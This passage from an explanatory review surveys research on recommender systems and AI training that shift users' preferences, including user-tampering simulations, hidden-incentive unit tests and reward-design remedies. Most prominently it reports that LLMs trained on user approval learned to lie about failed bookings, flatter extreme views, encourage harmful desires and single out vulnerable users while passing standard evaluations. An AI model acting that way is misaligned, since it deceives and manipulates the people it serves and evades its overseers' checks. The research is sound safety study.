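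Kalimeris and colleagues also tested a remedy on Facebook's video recommender. They selected people for whom a classifier had flagged more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week as containing borderline nudity. For half of these people, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Over three weeks, with 37,000 people in each group, the treated group saw progressively less of this content and interacted with videos up to 2% more. The remedy therefore changed what people saw and did, but the test doesn't show that the recommender had changed their tastes in the first place, because they might have been seeing videos they never much liked.

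In later simulations, recommenders often make users' choices more alike without narrowing the range each user chooses from. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) compares several recommenders on simulated purchases. All but the most accurate one led individuals to explore more, while the variety of purchases across the population fell. One made users up to 110% more similar. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that researchers call this combination the diversity paradox, and that evidence from real users often conflicts.

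### Podcasts and films

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), the best-known experiment on real users, found the reverse of the diversity paradox. It studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app offered each of them ten podcasts. One group got podcasts chosen based on their music listening, and the other got those most popular among people of the same sex, age group and country.

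Personalisation increased the number of podcasts people played by 29%. Among those who played any, it reduced the variety of each person's listening by 11.5%. The researchers measured variety by the entropy of the categories a person played, such as comedy or true crime, with $s_c$ as the share of plays in category $c$:

$$-\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$$

By this measure, Ana's variety would fall from 0.69 to 0.21 if she saw equal numbers of politics and sport stories before and after her 20 politics stories. The Spotify effect was much smaller than in this example. Personalisation narrowed each person's listening and also increased the differences between listeners by 6%.

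Personalisation also changed which people played at least one podcast, so comparing only those people could be misleading. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect separately for people who would have played a podcast whichever group they were in, and found nearly the same drop, 11.3%. The rise in differences between people is less surprising, since everyone in the comparison group with the same sex, age group and country saw the same ten podcasts.

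The experiment measured what people listened to, so its evidence on lasting preferences is indirect, and it suggests no large change. During the two weeks, people with personalised suggestions also listened to slightly less varied podcasts in parts of the app that the experiment had not altered, but all the main effects shrank quickly or disappeared once the experiment ended. The suggestions stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tested a single round of recommendations rather than a loop with retraining. Months of personalised suggestions might have a more lasting effect.

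Holtz and colleagues contrast their results with those of a 2019 experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which a recommender maintained or increased individual variety but reduced variety across the population. Holtz and colleagues suggest the difference comes from the algorithms, the settings and the measures of diversity. Lee and Hosanagar measured how sales were spread across products, which can change even if the mix of categories stays the same.

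Two recent studies of Netflix add evidence on what viewers as a whole choose. One, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), analysed a 60-day experiment in 2025 on about 8.6 million subscribers. One group kept the recommendation algorithms in use at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the experiment. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted viewing from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure.

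Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, give an explanation for this much like the one Haupt's model implies. A recommender that is unsure what someone wants falls back on popular titles, and better algorithms need less data to find a closer match. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a statistical model of Netflix viewing. It estimates that recommending titles by popularity would reduce viewing by 12%, an older matrix factorisation method would reduce it by 4%, and both would make consumption much less diverse.

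Both studies are about consumption, and neither rules out that each person's choices become narrower. If every viewer watched only one genre, but the genre differed from viewer to viewer, overall viewing would still be spread over many titles. The 2025 experiment also compared better algorithms with older ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining a recommender on choices it influenced.

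### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A field experiment on a short-video platform gives clearer evidence that the loop operates in practice. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

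Luo and colleagues say this happened because the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so, like the diner, it got little evidence that it was wrong. The campaign forced it to show celebrity videos, users responded, and the updated recommender kept showing similar content after the campaign ended.

On this account, the recommender discovered a taste that people already had. Exposure might also have strengthened the taste, as in step 3, and higher use alone cannot distinguish the two. Luo and colleagues support their explanation by showing that the platform changed which categories it recommended and that users differed depending on how much of the content they had seen before. These findings measure exposure and consumption, so they are better evidence that the recommender adapted than that people's preferences stayed the same.

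The effects lasted on the video platform, where the recommender learned from people's responses, but faded on Spotify, where the podcast suggestions did not adapt to responses during the experiment. A lasting change in behaviour may therefore come from a lasting change in the recommender rather than in the person. But the two platforms differ in many other ways, and Spotify also varied how prominently it displayed podcasts in the following months.

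### Political videos and political opinions

Only a few experiments have measured opinions as well as choices. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, run on a copy of YouTube's interface. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to four times. Some participants got two recommendations on the same side as the last video and two on the other side, while the rest got three on the same side and one on the other.

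The slanted recommendations led liberals to pick liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to pick them 12 points less often. If everyone had chosen at random, the shift would have been about 12 points in each case. Participants' existing views also affected their choices, since every group chose videos on its own side more often than chance would predict.

Liu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, about a week before the session and again straight afterwards, and found that they hardly moved. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The choice of first video, which the researchers randomised for moderates, had estimated effects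 two to three times that size, so the method could pick up changes in opinion.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and the researchers again found little effect on opinions. They also checked YouTube's actual recommendations and found that extreme videos led, on average, to slightly more moderate ones.

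These experiments measured immediate choices and short-term opinions. The average session lasted 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but short compared with years of use. The recommendations depended on the last video each person had watched, and no model was retrained on their choices. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure, effects on small groups of susceptible people, or effects of earlier versions of YouTube's algorithm.

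People's feelings about their opponents may be easier to change than their views on policy. During the 2024 US election, researchers altered how much hostile political content people saw in their X feeds. *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, in The Decoder, reports that people who saw more of it felt more anger and sadness, while those who saw less spent less time on the platform. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain argues that the findings help explain the mixed results of earlier experiments, because changing a feed's hostility measurably affects polarisation, while changing its political balance often does little. The expert also warns that the effects were short-term and may have been larger because of the election and because participants' feeds were already political.

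The X result suggests that a myopic recommender could make people more hostile if hostile posts get more clicks, even if it isn't rewarded for making them hostile. It is less clear whether redesigning recommenders would reduce polarisation. *Consensus or conflict*, a 2026 review, finds that studies of redesigned recommenders mostly show changes in what people see, and much less often show a matching fall in polarisation.

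## When training rewards a system for changing people's preferences

Training did not reward the news app for narrowing Ana's tastes. Social media companies typically design their algorithms to maximise click-through, the chance that a user clicks on an item. In *Human Compatible* (2019), however, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the way to do this on real platforms is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", and that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post that quotes the passage, calls this a bold and surprising claim and asks what supports it. The answer depends partly on how far ahead a recommender's training counts clicks.

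### How a longer horizon creates an incentive

Suppose a user always clicks on 60% of the sport stories they see. They click on only 50% of politics stories at first, but each one they see closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 100%. A myopic recommender shows sport, which has the higher initial click rate, and gets 12 clicks from 20 stories on average. Showing politics every time would get fewer clicks at first but 15.6 in total. A recommender trained on the total therefore shows politics. This gets more clicks only because it changes the user; if their click rate for politics stayed at 50%, sport would be the better choice over any period.

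The horizon is the number of steps whose rewards the training counts. Over $T$ stories, politics gets $T - 5(1-0.9^T)$ clicks and sport gets $0.6T$. Sport is slightly ahead after five stories (3.00 to 2.95) and politics is slightly ahead after six (3.66 to 3.60), so in this example the incentive appears once the horizon reaches six.

The myopic recommender could also end up showing politics if it happened to show three politics stories while exploring and raised the user's interest to 64%. But only the long-horizon recommender would give up clicks at the start to raise the user's interest in politics.

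### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues define three terms for such cases. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the system's performance. It is revealed if the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the system actually behaves that way.

Suppose a company scores its recommender on accuracy, and some kinds of user are easier to predict than others. The recommender then has an incentive to drive away the unpredictable users. A myopic algorithm can hide this incentive because it gets no feedback on how its choices affect who comes back. An outer layer of training that compares several recommenders after a month of use could reveal it. Even then, a recommender might not act on the incentive, perhaps because it hasn't learned which stories put people off, or because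 changing the interests of the users who stay improves accuracy more.

Engineers often rely on hiding incentives from a model. For example, a model would score better on a test if it memorised the answers, so engineers keep the test data out of training. The incentive still exists, and leaked test data would reveal it. Krueger and colleagues worry that a harmless-looking change to a training method could similarly reveal an incentive to change users.

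It is hard to confirm that an incentive is hidden just by watching a system, because a system that is too small or has had too little training may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", problems so simple that a system should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

### Two unit tests

In the first test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, predicting just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 on the current step and lowers it by 1 on the next. A system passes if it still predicts zero for both numbers.

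Ordinary training, which adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes settings such as the learning rate. This method trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly varies the settings. Performance was still measured by prediction error, but large populations often failed the test. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 made its own later numbers easier to predict, so its error fell and the method tended to copy it. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain such a learner, and with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of copying.

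The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained their agents to count only the current reward, so the agents should defect. Cooperation is a failure because the agent gives up reward now to improve its future circumstances. Agents with ordinary training defected, but population-based training often produced cooperation.

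One reason is that the outer layer evaluates agents over a longer period than their own training does. When Krueger and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, agents cooperated only if that algorithm counted more than one step. But population-based training produced some cooperation even when it copied agents after every step. This is probably because an agent that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated last time too, so it tends to be in the higher-reward row of the table.

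The same correlation can mislead an agent without any outer layer. Krueger and colleagues trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and set it to ignore all future reward. In 3 of 5 runs, the agent still kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. If its previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent tends to repeat its previous move, so it mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. This can make the two actions look about equally good.

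In a larger set of 30 runs that included those five, 10 failed, and the failures persisted in much longer runs. But they depended on an artificial start, in which Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an invented memory of losing 0.5 by defecting and fixed its starting state as cooperation. Without a start like this, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting an algorithm to ignore the future doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it doesn't show that such failures are common.

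### Context swapping and a toy recommender

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. They run $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy after each step, so that learner $i$ is in copy $(i+t) \bmod N$ at time $t$. If a learner gives up reward to improve its copy, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive, which competes with it when the outer layer selects which learners to copy.

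In both unit tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, and every Q-learning agent passed. The main exception was a population of only ten agents with copying after every step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

The researchers also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click on and chose one for the top position. Seeing an article there always increased that user type's interest in the topic, and changed how often users of that type came back, depending on how much the article interested them. Drift would therefore occur under any training method, and the researchers tested whether population-based training would produce more of it.

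Over 20 trials, accuracy rose faster with population-based training than with ordinary training. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Some of the extra drift could have come from faster learning, so the researchers also compared the methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training below about 60% accuracy and more drift above it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners could make use of the revealed incentive.

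The pattern held only if the user types were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than people's interests did. The researchers call the environment an extremely crude representation of reality.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift in this environment, and without population-based training it slowed learning. Each copy's audience developed differently, so a recommender that had adapted to one audience kept moving to others that needed different predictions. This problem did not arise in the unit tests, where the same behaviour was correct in every copy. Real groups of users also differ, so context swapping may be least useful in real recommender systems, where people would most want to use it.

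### User tampering

Krueger and colleagues' toy recommender learned to predict clicks, and its incentive came from the outer layer, but a reinforcement learning recommender can have a long horizon from the start. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call it "user tampering" when such a recommender manipulates people's opinions to get more engagement from them later.

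A recommender has records of what people click on, but not why. Suppose two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because politics interests them and the other because their friends are in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but they will probably respond differently to an article about national politics. Their opinions are therefore a hidden cause of their clicks. Recommendations can change those opinions, so there is a causal path from a recommendation to a person's opinions, then to their later clicks and the recommender's reward.

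Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the recommender can increase its expected reward by tampering. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if its choices had no effect on preferences. The long-horizon recommender in the sport example does exploit it, because it would show sport if the user's interest in politics never grew.

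Researchers had already proposed ways to stop agents from tampering with their own reward functions, but Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these don't help here. The recommender changes the people whose clicks its reward function counts, while the function itself stays as its designers wrote it. Several of the proposed fixes also require that the agent's observations reveal nothing about users' opinions, but a recommender can't learn without observing whether people liked its previous suggestions.

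Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender to see whether an algorithm would exploit the path. It recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Each article from the opposing side raises the user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75%. They based this rule loosely on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

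Showing this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. If eight right-wing articles were enough to reach the maximum, they would lose 2.4 clicks in total, and each later left-wing article would gain 0.35. Fifteen of those left-wing articles would bring in an extra 5.25 clicks.

The trained Q-learning recommender behaved accordingly with left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried centrist and left-wing articles to find out what the user liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, even though few got clicks, and in the second half it mostly showed left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The simulation gave it no way to polarise the centrist user, so it recommended what that user already liked. It went through the same three phases with types of user not included in its training.

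A much simpler recommender did about as well. It chose at random for the first ten suggestions and then stuck with whichever source had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly led to the manipulative strategy even though a far less manipulative one earned similar rewards. The similar rewards also suggest that manipulation added little reward in this environment. The simple recommender may have benefited from some polarisation too, since about a third of its random suggestions would have come from the opposing side.

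The simulation shows that an algorithm can find this strategy when simulated users respond as programmed. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that it is weaker evidence of how tampering would look on a real platform, which has far more sources and users whose opinions also change for other reasons. A designer could also reward the change in opinions directly. Sparr (2022) studied simulated recommenders with such rewards in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, as a warning about future misuse rather than as evidence that platforms do this now.

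### Rewards that change with the person

The obvious alternative to rewarding clicks is to reward a system for giving people what they want. This instruction becomes ambiguous if the system can change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the problem with what they call dynamic-reward Markov decision processes. These add one element to the usual reinforcement learning setting, a variable $\theta$ for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world, and each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The total reward over $H$ steps is

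$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

and someone has to decide which $\theta$ to use at each step.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer, or do nothing. Bob as he is now gives 10 points to each step in which the system does nothing and −100 to each step in which it shows him conspiracy theories. As a believer, he would give −100 to doing nothing and 100 to being shown more. Over three steps, the totals are:

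| Whose scores count | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as a believer | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | 30 | 100 |

The last row adds up Bob's actual reactions as they happen, which is roughly what a reinforcement learning recommender does when it counts clicks. Showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 points once and gains 100 at every later step, so it has the highest total over any horizon longer than two steps. The system would maximise Bob's satisfaction by doing something he strongly objected to at the start.

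A defender of the moment-by-moment total could reply that if the change were so bad, Bob's original score for it should be much lower than −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that the believer could then raise his own scores, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop. Adding the scores together also assumes that a point means the same thing to both.

They compare eight objectives, each of which chooses $\theta$ differently. A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows why protecting a person's original wishes doesn't settle the matter. Derek longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he was a poet he would hate it. For seven of the objectives, the best behaviour in the two examples is:

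| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Shows conspiracy theories | Does nothing |
| Final | The person at the end | Shows conspiracy theories | Encourages poetry until the last step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Does nothing | Encourages poetry |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Does nothing | Encourages poetry |
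| Myopic | The person now, for one step only | Does nothing | Encourages poetry |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how their preferences develop | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of the person | Does nothing | Does nothing |

The eighth objective lets designers pick one version of the person as the right judge, so its results depend on their choice.

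The initial objective also has a problem that doesn't show up in Bob's case. If Bob had already been a believer when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him one, even if he later began to change his mind. Relearning his preferences from time to time might not help, because a believer would confirm that he wanted more.

The last objective in the table accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

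$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward according to $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which no other passing policy is better for one version without being worse for another. This allows influence that every version would welcome. But one version's objection is enough to block a policy, so often only inaction is left.

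All eight objectives therefore have flaws. Some lead to influence that people may not want, while others are so cautious that the system may be of little use. A better formula might not solve this. In a third example, Diana is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges and would want them even when tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana's case the same numbers as Bob's. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the other system should leave Bob alone can't get both answers from a rule based only on those numbers.

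A short horizon isn't a complete remedy either. Clickbait can win a click now but make users trust the recommender less later, so a recommender with a short horizon will show it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Lengthening the horizon can make some kinds of influence possible or rewarding for the first time, but it can also reveal the later drawbacks of others.

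The way language models are currently trained on human judgements is closest to the final objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, and by then it may have influenced them.

### Language models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when users themselves supply the ratings. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four kinds of conversation they studied, and similar training had similar effects on models with up to 27 billion parameters.

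In most cases, the model won approval without changing what anyone wanted. Some simulated users who came to it for emotional support already had a harmful desire, and it learned to encourage them because they rated encouragement highly. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with their views, however extreme. In a third setting, users asked it to make a booking, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure, so the model learned to report that the booking had gone through, which gave them a false belief but didn't change the trip they wanted.

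In the fourth setting, training comes closer to rewarding the model for changing people. Simulated users who were unsure whether to do something harmful asked the model for advice. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The simulation assumed that users who went ahead would have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model got higher ratings by changing their decision. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. They measured what the simulated users chose to do, which doesn't show a lasting change in what those users wanted.

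The model also sometimes tried to talk users out of a booking it couldn't make, for example by raising doubts about the weather. This became more common when the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The filter stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings but missed the subtler discouragement. In the other settings, filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, whereas mixing in ordinary safety training data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the total.

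Averages can hide this kind of behaviour. In one version of the emotional-support setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved well with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

If Russell's argument is right, longer horizons should lead to more manipulation. Williams and colleagues mainly used conversations of one or two steps. When they tried up to ten, they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but training was too unstable for this to be strong evidence. They ran no experiments with real users, which would have been costly and ethically difficult. Their results show that training can lead a model to find and exploit weaknesses in feedback, but the evidence that it would lead a language model to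 reshape people's preferences is much weaker.

### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

In the experiments so far, training led a system to influence people, but designers can also deliberately change people's answers to fit a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people often choose between pairs of examples, and the system infers a reward function from their choices. This requires a preference model, an assumption about how people's choices follow from what they value. If people choose in some other way, the system may learn the wrong reward function. The usual solution is to improve the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead kept the model and changed how people answered.

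The participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move cost 1 point, each coin earned 1 and reaching the destination earned 50. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination. In clip A, it makes three moves away and collects two coins, and in clip B it makes three moves towards the destination. Someone who adds up the points in each clip will prefer A, which scores −1 to B's −3. But someone who judges how good the decisions were will prefer B, because the vehicle can go on to finish with a total of 44 points, compared with 40 after clip A.

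The most common preference model, called partial return, assumes that people add up the points. Another, called regret, assumes they judge how far the decisions fall short of the best possible ones. Both turn the difference into a probability using the logistic function, and for these clips they give

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{4}} \approx 0.02$$

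If a participant prefers clip B because it shows better decisions, an algorithm that assumes partial return will tend to misread what they value.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to make participants' answers fit one model or the other. The first was to show participants each clip's partial return or regret. This worked for both models, and algorithms generally learned better reward functions from the answers. It isn't practical outside an experiment because calculating those figures requires the reward function that the algorithm is meant to learn.

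The researchers then taught people to apply a preference model themselves. This also made answers fit both models better, but only the regret training led to clearly better learned behaviour. When participants learned a model in one game and then judged clips from another, only the partial-return training carried over. The researchers suspect that learning a harder rule and then a new game tired participants. Rewording the question, the easiest method, had reliable effects only for some models in some settings.

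This is a deliberate case of changing the world to fit a fixed model. The algorithm's assumption about people stays the same, and the interface reduces the algorithm's errors by changing how people respond. The simulated recommender learned to polarise its users, but here the researchers, not the algorithm, cause the change.

The researchers also aimed to change only how people expressed their preferences, not what they valued. The two are easy to separate in a game where the researchers have told everyone what each coin is worth. Separating them would be harder with questions about politics or how a chatbot should behave, where nobody has an independent record of what the participants value. Teaching people how to judge an answer might then also change what they think a good answer is.

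### Systems in use

The experiments on recommenders and chatbots that learn to influence people all used simulated users, so they can't show how often real systems do this. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that major social media companies, including Facebook, had begun to train their recommenders with reinforcement learning, which could create an incentive to influence users. But the use of reinforcement learning alone doesn't show how far ahead a system counts rewards or whether influencing users would increase them.

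*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is hard for outsiders to monitor a deployed recommender's effects without its owner's permission, which owners rarely give because the findings could damage their reputation. Researchers can examine many language models more directly, but they have no generally accepted way to demonstrate manipulation. The paper concludes that nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people even when their designers don't intend it.

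The paper also distinguishes incentive from intent. It defines a system as intending to influence someone if the system reasons or plans about how doing so will affect its objective. This does not imply that the system is conscious. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence. A recommender that influenced people only by accident would have no reason to adjust.

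A recommender that only learns from new clicks can change what real users watch, as in the sleep-reminder campaign, so such changes alone do not show that a recommender has pursued an incentive to change preferences. Stronger evidence would come from randomly assigning similar users to recommenders with short and long horizons, then measuring what each group chose once the recommendations stopped.

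## Measuring and limiting changes to people's preferences

A company could try to stop its recommender from changing users' tastes by penalising it whenever those tastes change, but the recommender would then have an incentive to keep them fixed. Suppose a user of a news app takes up cycling with a friend and starts to want cycling stories. If the penalty were large enough, the recommender would do best by hiding those stories until the interest faded. A recommender with no incentive to change or preserve tastes would show cycling stories to someone who wanted them, but would not promote cycling to create the interest.

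Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of an agent's environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since designers may have no agreed way to rank them, or may think it wrong to try. The paper's training method therefore tries to remove the agent's incentive to influence these beliefs in any direction, rather than rewarding it for producing the right ones.

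### Cutting one path to the reward

A causal diagram has an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. For a recommender rewarded for clicks, a simple version looks like this:

```
recommendations ──────────────────→ clicks (reward)
       │                               ↑
       └─── cut ───→ preferences ──────┘
```

Recommendations affect clicks directly, because people can click only on what they see. They also affect later clicks by changing what people like. Everitt and others had already proved that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if the causal diagram contains a path from the agent's action, through that thing, to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrow from recommendations to preferences, along with any indirect route between them. They keep the arrow from preferences to clicks, so the recommender still benefits from knowing what people like.

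The cut exists only in the calculation that scores the recommender. If $a$ is a possible action and $\bar a$ is a default action that the designers have chosen, the score of $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\right]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the preferences the person would have had after the default action. The recommender is rewarded for suiting those preferences, which its actions cannot change.

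In the earlier example, the user's liking for politics grew with each story they saw. Over 20 stories, politics got 15.6 clicks and sport got 12. If the calculation holds the user's preferences at their starting values, politics scores only 10, so the recommender shows sport instead.

Holding preferences fixed is the simplest of three ways to estimate $Z_{\bar a}$. Designers can also use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or simulate what would happen under a default policy they trust. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulation the most principled, but its result depends on the default. If the default alternates between sport and politics, the user would come to like politics anyway, and 20 politics stories would score about 13.5. A recommender that had to pick one topic for all 20 stories would again choose politics, but without any incentive to change the user.

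In a small test, an agent had to reach an ice cream before it melted. The long path earned 1 point and the short path 10, but a person was blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushed the person into the river. When the researchers treated the person's position as delicate and scored every action as if the person were still on the path, the agent took the long path.

The researchers then made the agent act at random 10% of the time. When a random action knocked the person into the river, the agent took the short path, which was now clear. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often the right response, because the agent is adapting to a change it did not seek. But an agent with no incentive to affect the person's location also has no incentive to help them out of the river.

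*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects these diagrams to intention. Under its definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. Removing the path therefore prevents the agent from intending the outcome, though the agent may still cause it.

### Why preferences still drift

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender, in which population-based training had increased the drift in users' interests. They chose which learners to copy by scoring how well each one's recommendations would have suited the counterfactual preferences. In 100 runs, all three ways of estimating those preferences reduced the drift by similar amounts. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced drift early on but led to more of it later.

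Much of the drift remained, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. An accurate recommender changed them faster, because it kept showing users the same topics.

The method is therefore safe only if side effects on the delicate part of the environment are unlikely to be bad, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a hammer. Political opinions may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. But if the stories that interest a user most also happen to radicalise them, a recommender will radicalise them even without an incentive to do so. One such case shows that a system is unstable, but stability is very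 hard to prove.

The calculation is also difficult outside a simulation. Nobody can observe how a person would respond to one feed with the tastes they would have developed on another, so designers generally can't measure the effect over more than one step by experiment alone. They need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to decide which parts of a person's mind to treat as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

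### Estimating preference shifts before release

Measuring the shift itself can catch changes that a recommender had no incentive to cause. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues propose doing this before a company releases a new recommender:

1. **Learn how preferences change.** Train a neural network on records of the lists that users saw and the items they chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, and a fixed formula, called the choice model, converts these into a prediction of the next choice.
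2. **Simulate the new recommender.** Start with a user's history, let the new recommender produce a list, and use the network to simulate a choice. Add both to the history and repeat.
3. **Compare the result with "safe shifts".** These are changes that the designers have some reason to trust. Carroll and colleagues use two, which are no change at all and the change that random recommendations would cause.
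4. **Penalise the distance.** Train the recommender to get engagement while staying close to the safe shifts.

The distance for a series of choices is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ describes the chosen item, $u_t$ is the user's preferences at that point, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what they would have been under a safe shift. Each product is the item's value to a person with those preferences. If a video is worth 0.9 to the user now but would have been worth 0.2 after a safe shift, it adds 0.7 to the distance. The measure covers only items that the user chooses. If a recommender let someone's interest in jazz fade by never showing them any, the distance might not reflect it.

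Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences they represented as directions on a circle. All the users started near 130°. Users made more consistent choices near 80° and 270° than elsewhere, which made them easier to engage, so a recommender could gain by moving people there. The researchers compared policies with a combined score, which adds the value of the chosen items under the user's actual preferences to their value under each of the two safe shifts:

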